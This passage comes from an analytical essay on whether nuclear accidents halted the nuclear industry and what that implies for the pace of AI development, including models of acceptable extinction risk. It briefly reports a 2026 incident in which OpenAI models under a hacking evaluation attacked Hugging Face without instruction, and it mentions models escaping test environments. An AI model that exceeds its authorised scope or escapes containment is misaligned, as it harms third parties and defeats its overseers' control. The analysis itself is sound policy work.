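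| South Korea | A state-owned utility | Kept building after all three; planned a gradual phase-out in 2017 but dropped it in 2022 | Still building |
| China | State-owned companies | Stopped approving new reactors for about 19 months after Fukushima | Builds more reactors than any other country |

State ownership alone does not explain the pattern, because Italy had it too, and democracy does not, because France kept building. Distance from the accident does not explain it either. The Kennan Institute, a research centre on Russia and its neighbours, notes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory, and Ukraine itself came to get more than half its electricity from reactors.

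Electricity demand and politics help more to explain why countries responded differently. In China and South Korea, demand for electricity was growing quickly, so giving up reactors would have been expensive. Opponents could force a decision through a referendum in Italy and through Green politicians in government in Germany. In France, a central government and a single utility had already committed themselves to a large programme. Six countries are too few to prove any of this, but they do show that a major accident doesn't always have the same effect.

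Nuclear power in Germany began to decline well before Fukushima. In 2000 the government agreed to phase out nuclear power. It extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed that decision within months of the accident. Fukushima determined when the reactors closed, and perhaps whether some of them closed at all. In Japan, by contrast, the accident stopped a working industry that had plans to expand.

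Elsewhere, Fukushima had little effect on nuclear power at first. Power Magazine's *What Worldwide Nuclear Growth Slowdown?* reports that the world still had 435 reactors at the end of 2011, with only 2% less capacity than a year before. China and Russia remained the main centres of construction.

Koomey and Hultman point out that France, Germany and Britain also had delays and higher costs, although none of them had an accident like Three Mile Island. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the 1986 accident as just one of several things that held the industry back.

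### The revival and its limits

The United States has already had one failed nuclear revival this century. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*, companies filed 17 applications for new plants in 2007 and 2008, one in 2009 and none in 2010. Interest had again faded before the next big accident, at Fukushima in March 2011.

Only two reactors from that wave have opened, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Their owners expected to pay $14 billion but paid more than $30 billion. Utilities in South Carolina spent $9 billion on another pair before giving up in 2017. These projects suggest that cost could still stop a nuclear revival, even without an accident.

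Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, when it closed 15 years before its licence was due to expire. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons for American closures. Microsoft has since agreed to support a restart, according to Energy Monitor (2026), and the owner, Constellation, has been aiming for 2027. The growth in demand that disappeared in the 1970s has partly come back because data centres need a lot of power.

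The owner of Palisades, a Michigan plant that closed in 2022, won approval in 2025 to return it to service. But restarting an old reactor avoids most of the construction that made new reactors so expensive, so these projects are weak evidence of whether companies can afford to build again.

Public support has recovered too. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. Thirty-three countries have backed a declaration to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050.

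In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. They set a goal of quadrupling American capacity by 2050, limit decisions on new reactors to 18 months, and direct the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the assumption that even tiny doses of radiation cause harm. If Devanney is right about what made reactors expensive, these changes should eventually make them cheaper to build. Too few new plants have reached construction to tell yet.

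Some supporters of nuclear power fear the government is risking another loss of trust. Lovering, in *When Power Becomes a Liability*, points out that Trump fired an NRC commissioner without cause and that an official said the agency would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". In SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*, the physicist Edwin Lyman objects to a proposal that would let some companies build reactors without thick containment structures.

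The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls sustained public confidence "key to siting and building nuclear power plants". The experience of 1977 shows that confidence alone does not get plants built, but losing it can be enough to close them, as happened in Italy.

### How much each cause contributed

The grades below apply to the American decline, with other countries added where an accident had a clearly different effect.

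| Cause | Importance | Reason for the grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak demand and spare capacity | High | Both appeared in the same years as the collapse in orders |
| Rising construction costs | High | New reactors had lost their price advantage over coal by 1978, and cost has hindered every later revival |
| Regulation before 1979 | Medium to high | It caused part of the rise in costs, but nobody has managed to separate it fully from poor management |
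| High interest rates | Low for orders, medium for cancellations | Real rates became high only after orders had stopped |
| Three Mile Island | Medium | It added to costs and probably to cancellations, and it may have prevented a recovery |
| Chernobyl | Low in the United States, high in Italy | American orders had ended years earlier, while Italy closed working plants |
| Fukushima | Low in the United States, high in Japan and Germany | It shut down Japan's reactors and hastened Germany's exit |

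The grade for Three Mile Island is the least certain. Utilities had less spare capacity later in the 1980s, and they might have returned to nuclear power then if the accident had not made it so unpopular and even more expensive. A large recovery would have been unlikely because of the high cost of reactors, but the records are not enough to rule it out.

American reactor orders fell before the accident at Three Mile Island, which weakens the claim that one accident stopped a healthy industry. The earlier fall also makes Three Mile Island a poor test of what an accident does to an industry that is still growing fast. Japan is a better test. A single accident there led the country to shut down all its reactors within 14 months.

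## What the retreat from nuclear power cost, and what delaying AI would cost

Japan replaced the power from its idle reactors largely by burning more coal, oil and gas. In the fiscal year after the Fukushima accident, its nuclear output fell by 63% and its fossil-fuel generation rose by 26%, according to *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013). Smoke from these fuels kills people, so a country that gives up reactors to avoid accidents can increase deaths from air pollution. Researchers have tried to measure this trade-off, and their answers depend mostly on what they think would otherwise have supplied the electricity.

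### Deaths that reactors prevented

Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil-fuel plants would otherwise have produced each country's nuclear output for each year. They then multiplied that output by the number of deaths each fuel causes per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) and subtracted the deaths caused by nuclear power. Air pollution would have caused most of the prevented deaths.

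The result depends on assuming that coal would have replaced about 95% of the nuclear output and gas the rest. This is reasonable for these reactors, because utilities built most of them before 1990 and efficient gas plants that could have done the same job only became available in the early 1990s. But gas kills about a tenth as many people as coal per unit of electricity, so if gas had replaced all of the nuclear output, the same method would give about 180,000 deaths instead of 1.84 million. The death rates are also uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction, so the coal-based estimate could be as low as 460,000 or as high as 7 million.

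Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues published a critique of Kharecha and Hansen's paper. The two replied that they had never assumed nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels, and that they had reported averages with ranges, not just the worst figures for coal.

The 1.84 million figure covers reactors that ran. To estimate how many deaths the reactors that didn't run would have prevented, one can apply the same death rates to a large one-gigawatt reactor. If it runs 85% of the time, it produces about 7.4 terawatt-hours a year.

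| What supplies the electricity instead | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Extra deaths per year for each missing reactor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal, at Chinese death rates | 77 | 570 |
| Coal, at European death rates | 29 | 210 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 | 20 |
| Wind or solar power | similar to nuclear | about 0 |

Estimates of how many reactors the accidents stopped range from about 20 to 389 or more. Replacing 20 reactors with gas would cause about 400 extra deaths a year, while replacing 389 with coal would cause about 83,000 at European death rates. Some of the cancellations by American utilities in the 1970s may have caused no deaths, because the demand those plants were meant to serve never appeared. Any single death toll for the decline of nuclear power therefore depends on large guesses about how many reactors were lost and which fuel replaced them.

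### Closing reactors that already worked

The evidence is better for reactors that a government closed early, because researchers can count them and observe what replaced them. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant records to estimate how the plants would have run if Germany had kept its reactors open after Fukushima. They found that coal plants and imported electricity filled most of the gap, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that cost came from some 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, a figure that Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) publicized.

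Those numbers imply a value of at least $7.6 million for each death, so the dollar total depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. In the 2022 journal version, Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The main uncertainty is how much wind and solar power Germany would have built with its reactors still running. If the phase-out prompted some of that construction, the closures cost less than the study suggests.

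After Japan shut down its reactors, imported fuel made electricity more expensive, so households used less of it and more people died in very cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Neidell and colleagues counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They thought higher electricity prices had probably killed more people than both combined within four years, or more than 340 a year.

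That comparison is the weakest part of their work, because they had to extend their results from the places they studied to the whole country to make it. If the accident's toll includes all 2,350 of Fukushima Prefecture's disaster-related deaths, higher prices would take about seven years to cause more deaths than the accident. The abstract of the 2021 journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident.

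The Japanese government could also have prevented the deaths without restarting any reactors, by paying for poor households' heating. But the study does show that using less electricity can be harmful, which the table above might not make clear. People can safely do without electricity they don't need, but some die when high prices force them to turn off the heating.

### Setting the closures against the accidents

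The death toll from coal smoke is a statistical estimate, as is most of Chernobyl's, so a fair comparison uses estimates for both coal and nuclear power. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power caused 4,900 deaths from 1971 to 2009. They believe this figure is far too high, since they count only 43 deaths that scientists have conclusively attributed to radiation from Chernobyl.

Even if Chernobyl alone eventually kills 38,000 people, the upper end of IARC's range, the lowest coal-based estimate of lives saved by nuclear power, 460,000, is 12 times as large. The two numbers are close only if gas would have replaced every reactor and the lowest death rate for gas is correct, in which case nuclear power prevented about 40,000 deaths.

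The accidents look worse when measured in money. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of compensation, clean-up and decommissioning after Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion. That is as much as Germany's phase-out would cost over 20 to 60 years, by the published estimate. So closing the reactors could have paid for itself if Germany would otherwise have had an accident as expensive as Fukushima every few decades. But at Devanney's rate of one major accident per 3,000 reactor-years, Germany's 17 reactors would have had one about every 176 years, at an expected cost of about $1 billion a year. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the phase-out to look worthwhile.

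The advocates of speed are therefore right that closing working reactors and burning coal instead caused deaths, probably more than the closures prevented. Their larger claim, that caution about new reactors killed millions, holds only if many more reactors would otherwise have been built and coal was burned in their place for decades.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

No one can do this kind of accounting for AI, because there are no records of what an advanced system prevents or causes. Economists have instead asked how much risk people should accept for a given benefit. The best-known attempt is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He started with a rough calculation, and the result surprised him, according to *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an article from Stanford's SIEPR.

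In the simplest model in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance per year of killing everyone. Economists call this 1% chance a hazard rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Society chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off, which ends both the growth and the danger.

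To answer it, Jones uses utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for the people in it. A gamble is worth taking if it raises average utility, counting each outcome in proportion to its probability. Here extinction counts as zero, so society should choose the stopping time that maximises:

chance of surviving until then × utility of the living standard reached by then

Studies of what people will pay to avoid danger suggest that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of death is then as bad as losing 6% of one's consumption. A year of AI raises consumption by 10%, so at first the gain outweighs a 1% risk of death.

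The trade-off gets worse as people grow richer, because 10% more money benefits them less and they have a more comfortable life to lose. Once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, a 1% risk of death cancels out 10% growth, and society should switch the AI off. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

Jones compares several assumptions about this. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich a person already is. The other assumption shown below makes each doubling worth half as much as the one before. (Economists describe the two as a relative risk aversion of 1 and 2.)

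| | Every doubling adds the same utility | Each doubling adds half as much as the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years society should run the AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| Living standard at the end, compared with today | 55 times | 1.6 times |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4% |

The same technology with the same danger can therefore justify accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction or only a one-in-25 chance, depending on a fact about human psychology that economists have not settled. With the larger gamble, forty years of AI would make survivors 55 times richer, but average utility would be only about 12% higher than today after allowing for the one-in-three chance that no one survives.

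The second assumption also caps utility at a sixth above today's level, no matter how wealthy people become. Therefore, no economic benefit could justify a single gamble with more than a 14% chance of extinction.

The answer depends just as much on how large the danger is. If the hazard rate were 2% a year instead of 1%, the risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, and society should never switch the AI on under either assumption. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two.

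Jones's conclusion changes if AI also helps people live longer. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra car does. Bostrom notes in a review of earlier work that allowing for medical progress therefore greatly increases the total risk that people should tolerate. A richer population has good reason to be cautious about an AI that mainly adds to its wealth, but much less reason if the AI cures its diseases.

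The model assumes that the hazard rate stays the same however long society waits, so it leaves out the main reason for going slowly. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended it to include growth without AI and safety work during a pause. He later found that an error in the code had hidden some of the best solutions. With the error corrected, a pause is the best choice in cases where it was not before. An earlier model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), compares the danger of launching a superintelligence with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to take. He also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk than that, which is worrying if a few executives make the decision.

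### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today should often accept a high risk of extinction to get superintelligence soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves radically. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

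His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. An average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, people would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching it then increases life expectancy if:

(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 years > 40 years

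Bostrom calculates that developing superintelligence would raise people's life expectancy if the chance of extinction were below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. He says the calculation considers only life expectancy and does not show that a 97% risk would be acceptable.

The more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that the chance of disaster falls by a fixed proportion each year, for instance from 20% to 18% to 16.2%, while people keep dying of other causes. The best time to launch is then:

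t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the chance of disaster if the launch happened today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. The table shows some results from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

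| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

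The longest waits occur when the danger is great and safety research is moderately slow. Very fast research soon finishes most of the work, and if research achieves almost nothing, people die while waiting for a launch that is hardly any safer.

The table does not show how much risk of extinction remains at launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is as soon as it reaches about 19%, whether it started at 20% or at 80%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best time is when it reaches 69%, a level of risk few readers would guess from seeing only the 14-year wait.

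Bostrom then supposes that people care less about the distant future, so the enormous gain in lifespan counts for less, which usually makes the waits longer. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the 8-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, the waits get shorter again. He also allows for people valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth, but only slightly less, so the waits don't change much. Jones's results show how much a steep decline in the value of extra years can matter.

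The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not live through a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. In Bostrom's view, a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favor an earlier date.

He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should reach the ability to build superintelligence quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers will have the real system to test and can use it to help with the work. In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up development to reach the pause sooner. Developers can also use the test results to decide whether to launch or keep working, which a fixed launch date would not allow.

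This advice supports Amodei's view that time is worth more once there are informative models to study. But it assumes that developers can keep a finished superintelligence under control while they examine it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of moving to a more capable system from the danger of having the current one. A pause removes the first danger but not the second, so waiting a month is worthwhile only if what researchers learn reduces the risk of later development by more than the risk the current system poses during that month. In 2026 several companies' models got out of their test environments, which suggests that the second danger could be substantial.

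### Whose lives count?

Bostrom's paper counts only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future. This choice matters more than anything else in the model, because on an impersonal view extinction would prevent the lives of all later generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. He says he left the impersonal analysis out to keep the paper short, and he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth.

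In a comment on the online version, one reader tested how a little concern for future generations would change the wait, supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for them. In the case with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait would grow from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%.

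The model's death rate has a similar effect, even for someone who cares only about the living. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because a constant death rate has to be that high to give an average of 40 remaining years. The real figure is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are not yet old. With that figure in the formula, the same wait again comes out at about 11 years, though the true answer would be a little shorter because today's population will age in the meantime. The advice to hurry therefore comes partly from a simplification that overstates the death rate during the wait by a factor of about three.

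Other critics object to how Bostrom measures what is good for people. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that most people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves out both wishes. Bostrom replied that the paper does consider people's concern for their families, which can favor either slower or faster development, because the young also want their parents to live. He left people's wish for humanity's survival to a later analysis. Another commenter argued that any earlier generation reasoning this way would have gambled everyone's future on a slim chance of its own immortality.

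Defenders of the paper answered that most people do care mainly about those already alive. They cited low birth rates and a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. This evidence is weak. People can have few or no children and still be horrified at the thought that nobody will have any.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. He would want the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery comparison has the same weakness, because a patient who chooses a dangerous operation has agreed to it and risks only their own life.

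The list of possible outcomes is also open to objection. Narrower AI systems might help medicine extend lives without superintelligence, in which case people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify much longer delays, but he treats it as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is. A superintelligence that was badly designed, or that served a few powerful people, might leave everyone else alive in permanent servitude. If that is worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower than in any of these calculations.

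### A delay can end, but extinction cannot

Someone who dies of cancer a year before a cure arrives loses as much as someone whom an AI kills. But after a delay, the survivors and their children can still have the cure, while extinction would leave nobody to develop or use one. Similarly, countries that gave up reactors for a generation can build them again, as several now plan to do, although this does nothing for the people whom coal smoke killed in the meantime.

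One comment on Bostrom's paper compares a 97% chance that everyone dies with a policy that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% a lifespan of 1,400 years. The go-or-no-go calculation rates the two equally because each living person has the same life expectancy in both. The second policy is monstrous, but it would leave some people to continue the human race. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to distinguish killing people from allowing a risky technology to go ahead, and that some people would object to the unequal outcome.

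Many people would still die during a delay, and the permanence of extinction doesn't settle how long a delay to accept. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting 11 years instead of 8 months would mean about 620 million more deaths before the launch, at today's death rate. It would also cut the chance of extinction by about 12 percentage points, which on average saves close to a billion of the 8 billion people now alive. Waiting would therefore save more lives than it loses, even without counting future generations. But if safety research reduced the risk by only 1% a year, the same delay would save about 160 million people on average, far fewer than would die during it, so only concern for people not yet born could justify waiting.

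A society that delays launching AI can usually still launch it later, when it knows more, but it cannot undo a launch. That is a reason to wait a little longer than the averages alone would suggest, provided that somebody eventually decides to launch. Bostrom worries that this might not happen, because the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick. In any given year they may have good personal reasons to put off the launch, and their successors may have the same reasons a decade later.

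## Would a serious accident stop AI?

The backlash argument for a careful pace depends on the assumption that an accident could do to AI what Fukushima did to nuclear power in Japan. Most accidents have had milder effects. Companies or governments may stop work for weeks or months to find the fault, then resume. Or they may let work continue under tighter rules that make it slower and more expensive. A lasting halt, which for AI would mean that nobody builds more capable models for a decade or more, is much rarer. A serious AI accident would probably bring a brief pause and tighter rules. A lasting worldwide halt looks unlikely, although a single country could impose one on itself.

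### How AI differs from nuclear power

In the table's last column, "lower" means the feature makes a lasting halt less likely for AI than it was for reactors.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Frontier AI | Chance of a lasting halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost and life of each installation | Billions of dollars, about a decade to build, 40 years or more in use | Data centres cost billions, but developers soon replace each model | Lower |
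| Licensing | No reactor can run without a licence | American developers have not needed a licence to release a model | Lower |
| Number of users | Utilities run the reactors, and customers rarely know which plant supplies them | Hundreds of millions of people use AI directly | Lower |
| Substitutes | Coal and gas plants supply identical electricity | Existing models can do much of what a new one would | Lower for AI as a whole, higher for new models |
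| Military value | Small for power stations | Large | Lower |
| Ease of copying | Every reactor is a separate construction project | Anyone can copy a finished model, but training one takes vast computing power | Lower for use, higher for training |
| Fixing the blame | The accident happens at a known plant with a known owner | Investigators may not know which system was responsible, or whether AI was involved | Lower if the cause stays in doubt |

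AI is easier to stop than nuclear power was, and easier to restart. American reactor orders collapsed in 1975, but the number of working reactors kept rising until the late 1980s. If every developer stopped training new models, AI would stop improving within months. A utility that loses public support halfway through an 11-year reactor project can lose most of what it has spent. An AI company that pauses for six months loses sales, and perhaps its lead, but it can restart with the same computers and staff.

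Data centres are the part of the AI industry that most resembles a nuclear plant. They need land, a lot of electricity and the consent of local officials, and their neighbours can organise against them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that data centres featured prominently in major political races before the November midterm elections. But a company that is blocked in one town can often build in another.

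The NRC could stop new reactors from operating by withholding licences, and after Three Mile Island it issued no full-power licences until August 1980. Frontier AI models need no such licence. To halt AI, American politicians would have to pass a law or find an existing power that covers it, and the industry would have time to lobby against them. If an accident led Congress to require licences for frontier models, a later regulator could slow AI simply by taking a long time over each application.

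Households still had electricity when a nearby reactor closed, but people who rely on AI at work would notice immediately if it disappeared, so a total ban would have many opponents. A freeze on new frontier models would be easier to impose because it would take nothing away from those users. People can also use a technology without supporting it. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University Poll found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse.

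Militaries also want AI. The US Navy kept building nuclear-powered submarines after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, while the civilian industry shrank. Governments that restricted commercial AI after an accident would probably exempt their own military systems, and each would suspect its rivals of doing the same.

Two other differences make a halt more likely for AI. Unlike nuclear power before its first famous accident, AI is not popular. The worst plausible AI accidents would also be much larger than Chernobyl, so what people tolerated from reactors is a poor guide to how they would respond to one.

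### Accidents in other technologies

| Accident | What stopped | For how long | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R101 airship, 1930 | Britain's airship programme | Permanently | Britain scrapped the R101's sister ship |
| Hindenburg airship, 1937 | Passenger airships | Permanently | Aeroplanes took over the Atlantic route |
| Comet airliner, 1954 | One type of aircraft | About four years | A redesigned Comet returned, but Boeing won most of the market |
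| Concorde, 2000 | One type of aircraft | About 15 months | Airlines retired it in 2003 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | One type of aircraft | 20 months in the US | Returned to service with new software |
| Uber test car, 2018 | One company's road tests | About nine months | Uber later sold its self-driving division |
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | One company's driverless service | Permanently | General Motors stopped funding it in 2024 |
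| Waymo robotaxis, 2026 | Driverless freeway rides | Still paused in mid-November | Rides on city streets continued |

The availability of substitutes explains part of the pattern. Airship passengers could soon take aeroplanes, and Concorde passengers could take an ordinary jet and arrive a few hours later. Air travel as a whole had no such substitute, so aviation survived crashes that killed far more people than the Hindenburg did, including the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

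The technologies that recovered also had faults that engineers could find. To explain the Comet crashes, British investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it until the metal tore. They could then tell designers what to change. AI developers have no equivalent test and usually cannot point to the part of a model that failed. Regulators who wanted proof that a fault had been fixed might therefore keep a model out of use for much longer than an aeroplane.

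A halt is also easier when the authorities can limit it to one product or company. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX but let thousands of other airliners fly. They were similarly selective with driverless cars. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report. Its parent company, General Motors, spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before giving up.

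Waymo kept growing while Uber and Cruise failed. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. According to Fortune, Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Nobody had been hurt, and Waymo could cite millions of miles with fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Concorde's fleet of about a dozen aircraft was too small to produce comparable evidence.

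If AI followed this pattern, an accident would ruin one company and its rivals would take its customers. Amodei thinks the rivals share the underlying fault, at least in part. He writes that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Companies train frontier models in broadly similar ways, so a flaw in one model is some evidence of a flaw in the others. That would make a wider halt more reasonable than it was for driverless cars, though not necessarily more likely.

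### The pandemic as a counterexample

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an online forum post, started an argument over whether even a large disaster would change much. The post responds to a view it attributes to the writer David Chapman. On this view, governments did little to prevent the next pandemic after COVID-19 killed several million people and cost the world an enormous amount of money, so they would presumably do just as little after an AI disaster.

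The post's author answers that people treat a pandemic as a natural event, whereas they can blame a company for a reactor accident. If journalists could blame one big technology firm for millions of deaths, politicians would compete to condemn it, and AI research would nearly shut down. The author expects a response like the one to the 11 September 2001 attacks, with a new government department, bigger intelligence budgets and a war against a country that wasn't responsible.

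The post's main example is Three Mile Island, which the author says made new American reactors too expensive to build. But the order records show that reactor orders had collapsed before the accident. The accident is good evidence that people react strongly when there is someone to blame, but much weaker evidence that their reaction stops an industry.

COVID-19 fits neither side's argument well. Governments closed schools and borders within weeks of the outbreak, so they were clearly able to react, but they lost interest in prevention once the emergency had passed. An AI disaster could likewise lead to drastic measures in the first few months, with little left of them five years later.

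Commenters on the post suggested other reasons why governments treat reactors and pandemics differently. A ban costs the government almost nothing up front, and few voters notice growth that never happens, while preparing for a pandemic takes public money every year. By this reasoning, a ban on AI development looks politically easy. A country can also prevent meltdowns on its soil by closing its reactors, but it can't keep out a virus from abroad, and AI is more like the virus in this respect.

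The commenters' best objection is that the public might never agree on a culprit. One imagines a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. Some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later the evidence points fairly convincingly to AI, but the explosion is no longer news and nobody knows whose system did it. Doubt about the origin of COVID-19 has had a similar effect.

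Other commenters doubted that a ban would work, because companies could disguise AI research as ordinary computing or move it abroad, and the chips have many other uses. Someone defending the post compared the likely rules to the approvals that drug companies need before they can sell a medicine, and expected them to "extend timelines a little", which is a much smaller claim than the post's title makes. Another commenter thought rules would achieve little if someone could build a highly capable AI at home on a ten-year-old laptop, but could be surprisingly effective if it took specialised hardware that only large corporations could afford. Frontier models have so far needed specialised hardware of that kind.

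One participant agreed that a large disaster would lead to strong regulation and international agreements, but worried that small ones were more likely and would not have that effect. The events of 2026 partly test that worry.

### The Hugging Face incident and what followed

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, reported a security breach. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI said they had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", as ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports. Some people described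 this as AI going "rogue", but researchers replied that the word makes the models sound too human, since they were working towards a goal that people had set.

The incident injured nobody and cost little money. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent" but found it "mind-blowing" that the models had done it all autonomously. Two days after the disclosure, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI had declined to comment and that others had asked OpenAI for more transparency. The public could blame a particular company mainly because that company had identified itself. A developer whose model had caused deaths would have more reason to stay silent.

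Most of the reaction came from inside the industry. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and paused work on its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September. Employees of several companies had already signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, and Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. The same day, Altman committed OpenAI to one of Amodei's proposals, embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company). Around then, two Anthropic employees announced that they had resigned over safety. One of them, Joe Benton, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence".

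In October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). There was also a voluntary accord on AI that year. President Trump continued to oppose a slowdown because of competition with China, and the bill to outlaw superintelligence did not become law.

Development continued, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released new frontier models in November. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, found it striking that investors bought into Anthropic's share offering that month even though its chief executive had spent the autumn warning them about the technology.

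The incident led to brief pauses and promises of more oversight, but nothing close to a halt. Some of this might have happened anyway, since the attack was only one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting a slower pace. But the response was large for an accident that hurt nobody.

### Public opinion before and after

Three Mile Island cut approval of new nuclear plants by 23 percentage points between a 1977 poll and one taken just after the accident. No poll shows a comparable change after July 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans in late September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which it describes as "little changed" from March.

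Polls on the pace of AI suggest a small shift in opinion at most. In a January Fox News poll, 59% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly, 33% thought the pace was about right and 6% thought it was too slow, according to Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. In a similar October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Different pollsters asked the two questions in different words, which could by itself account for the five-point gap.

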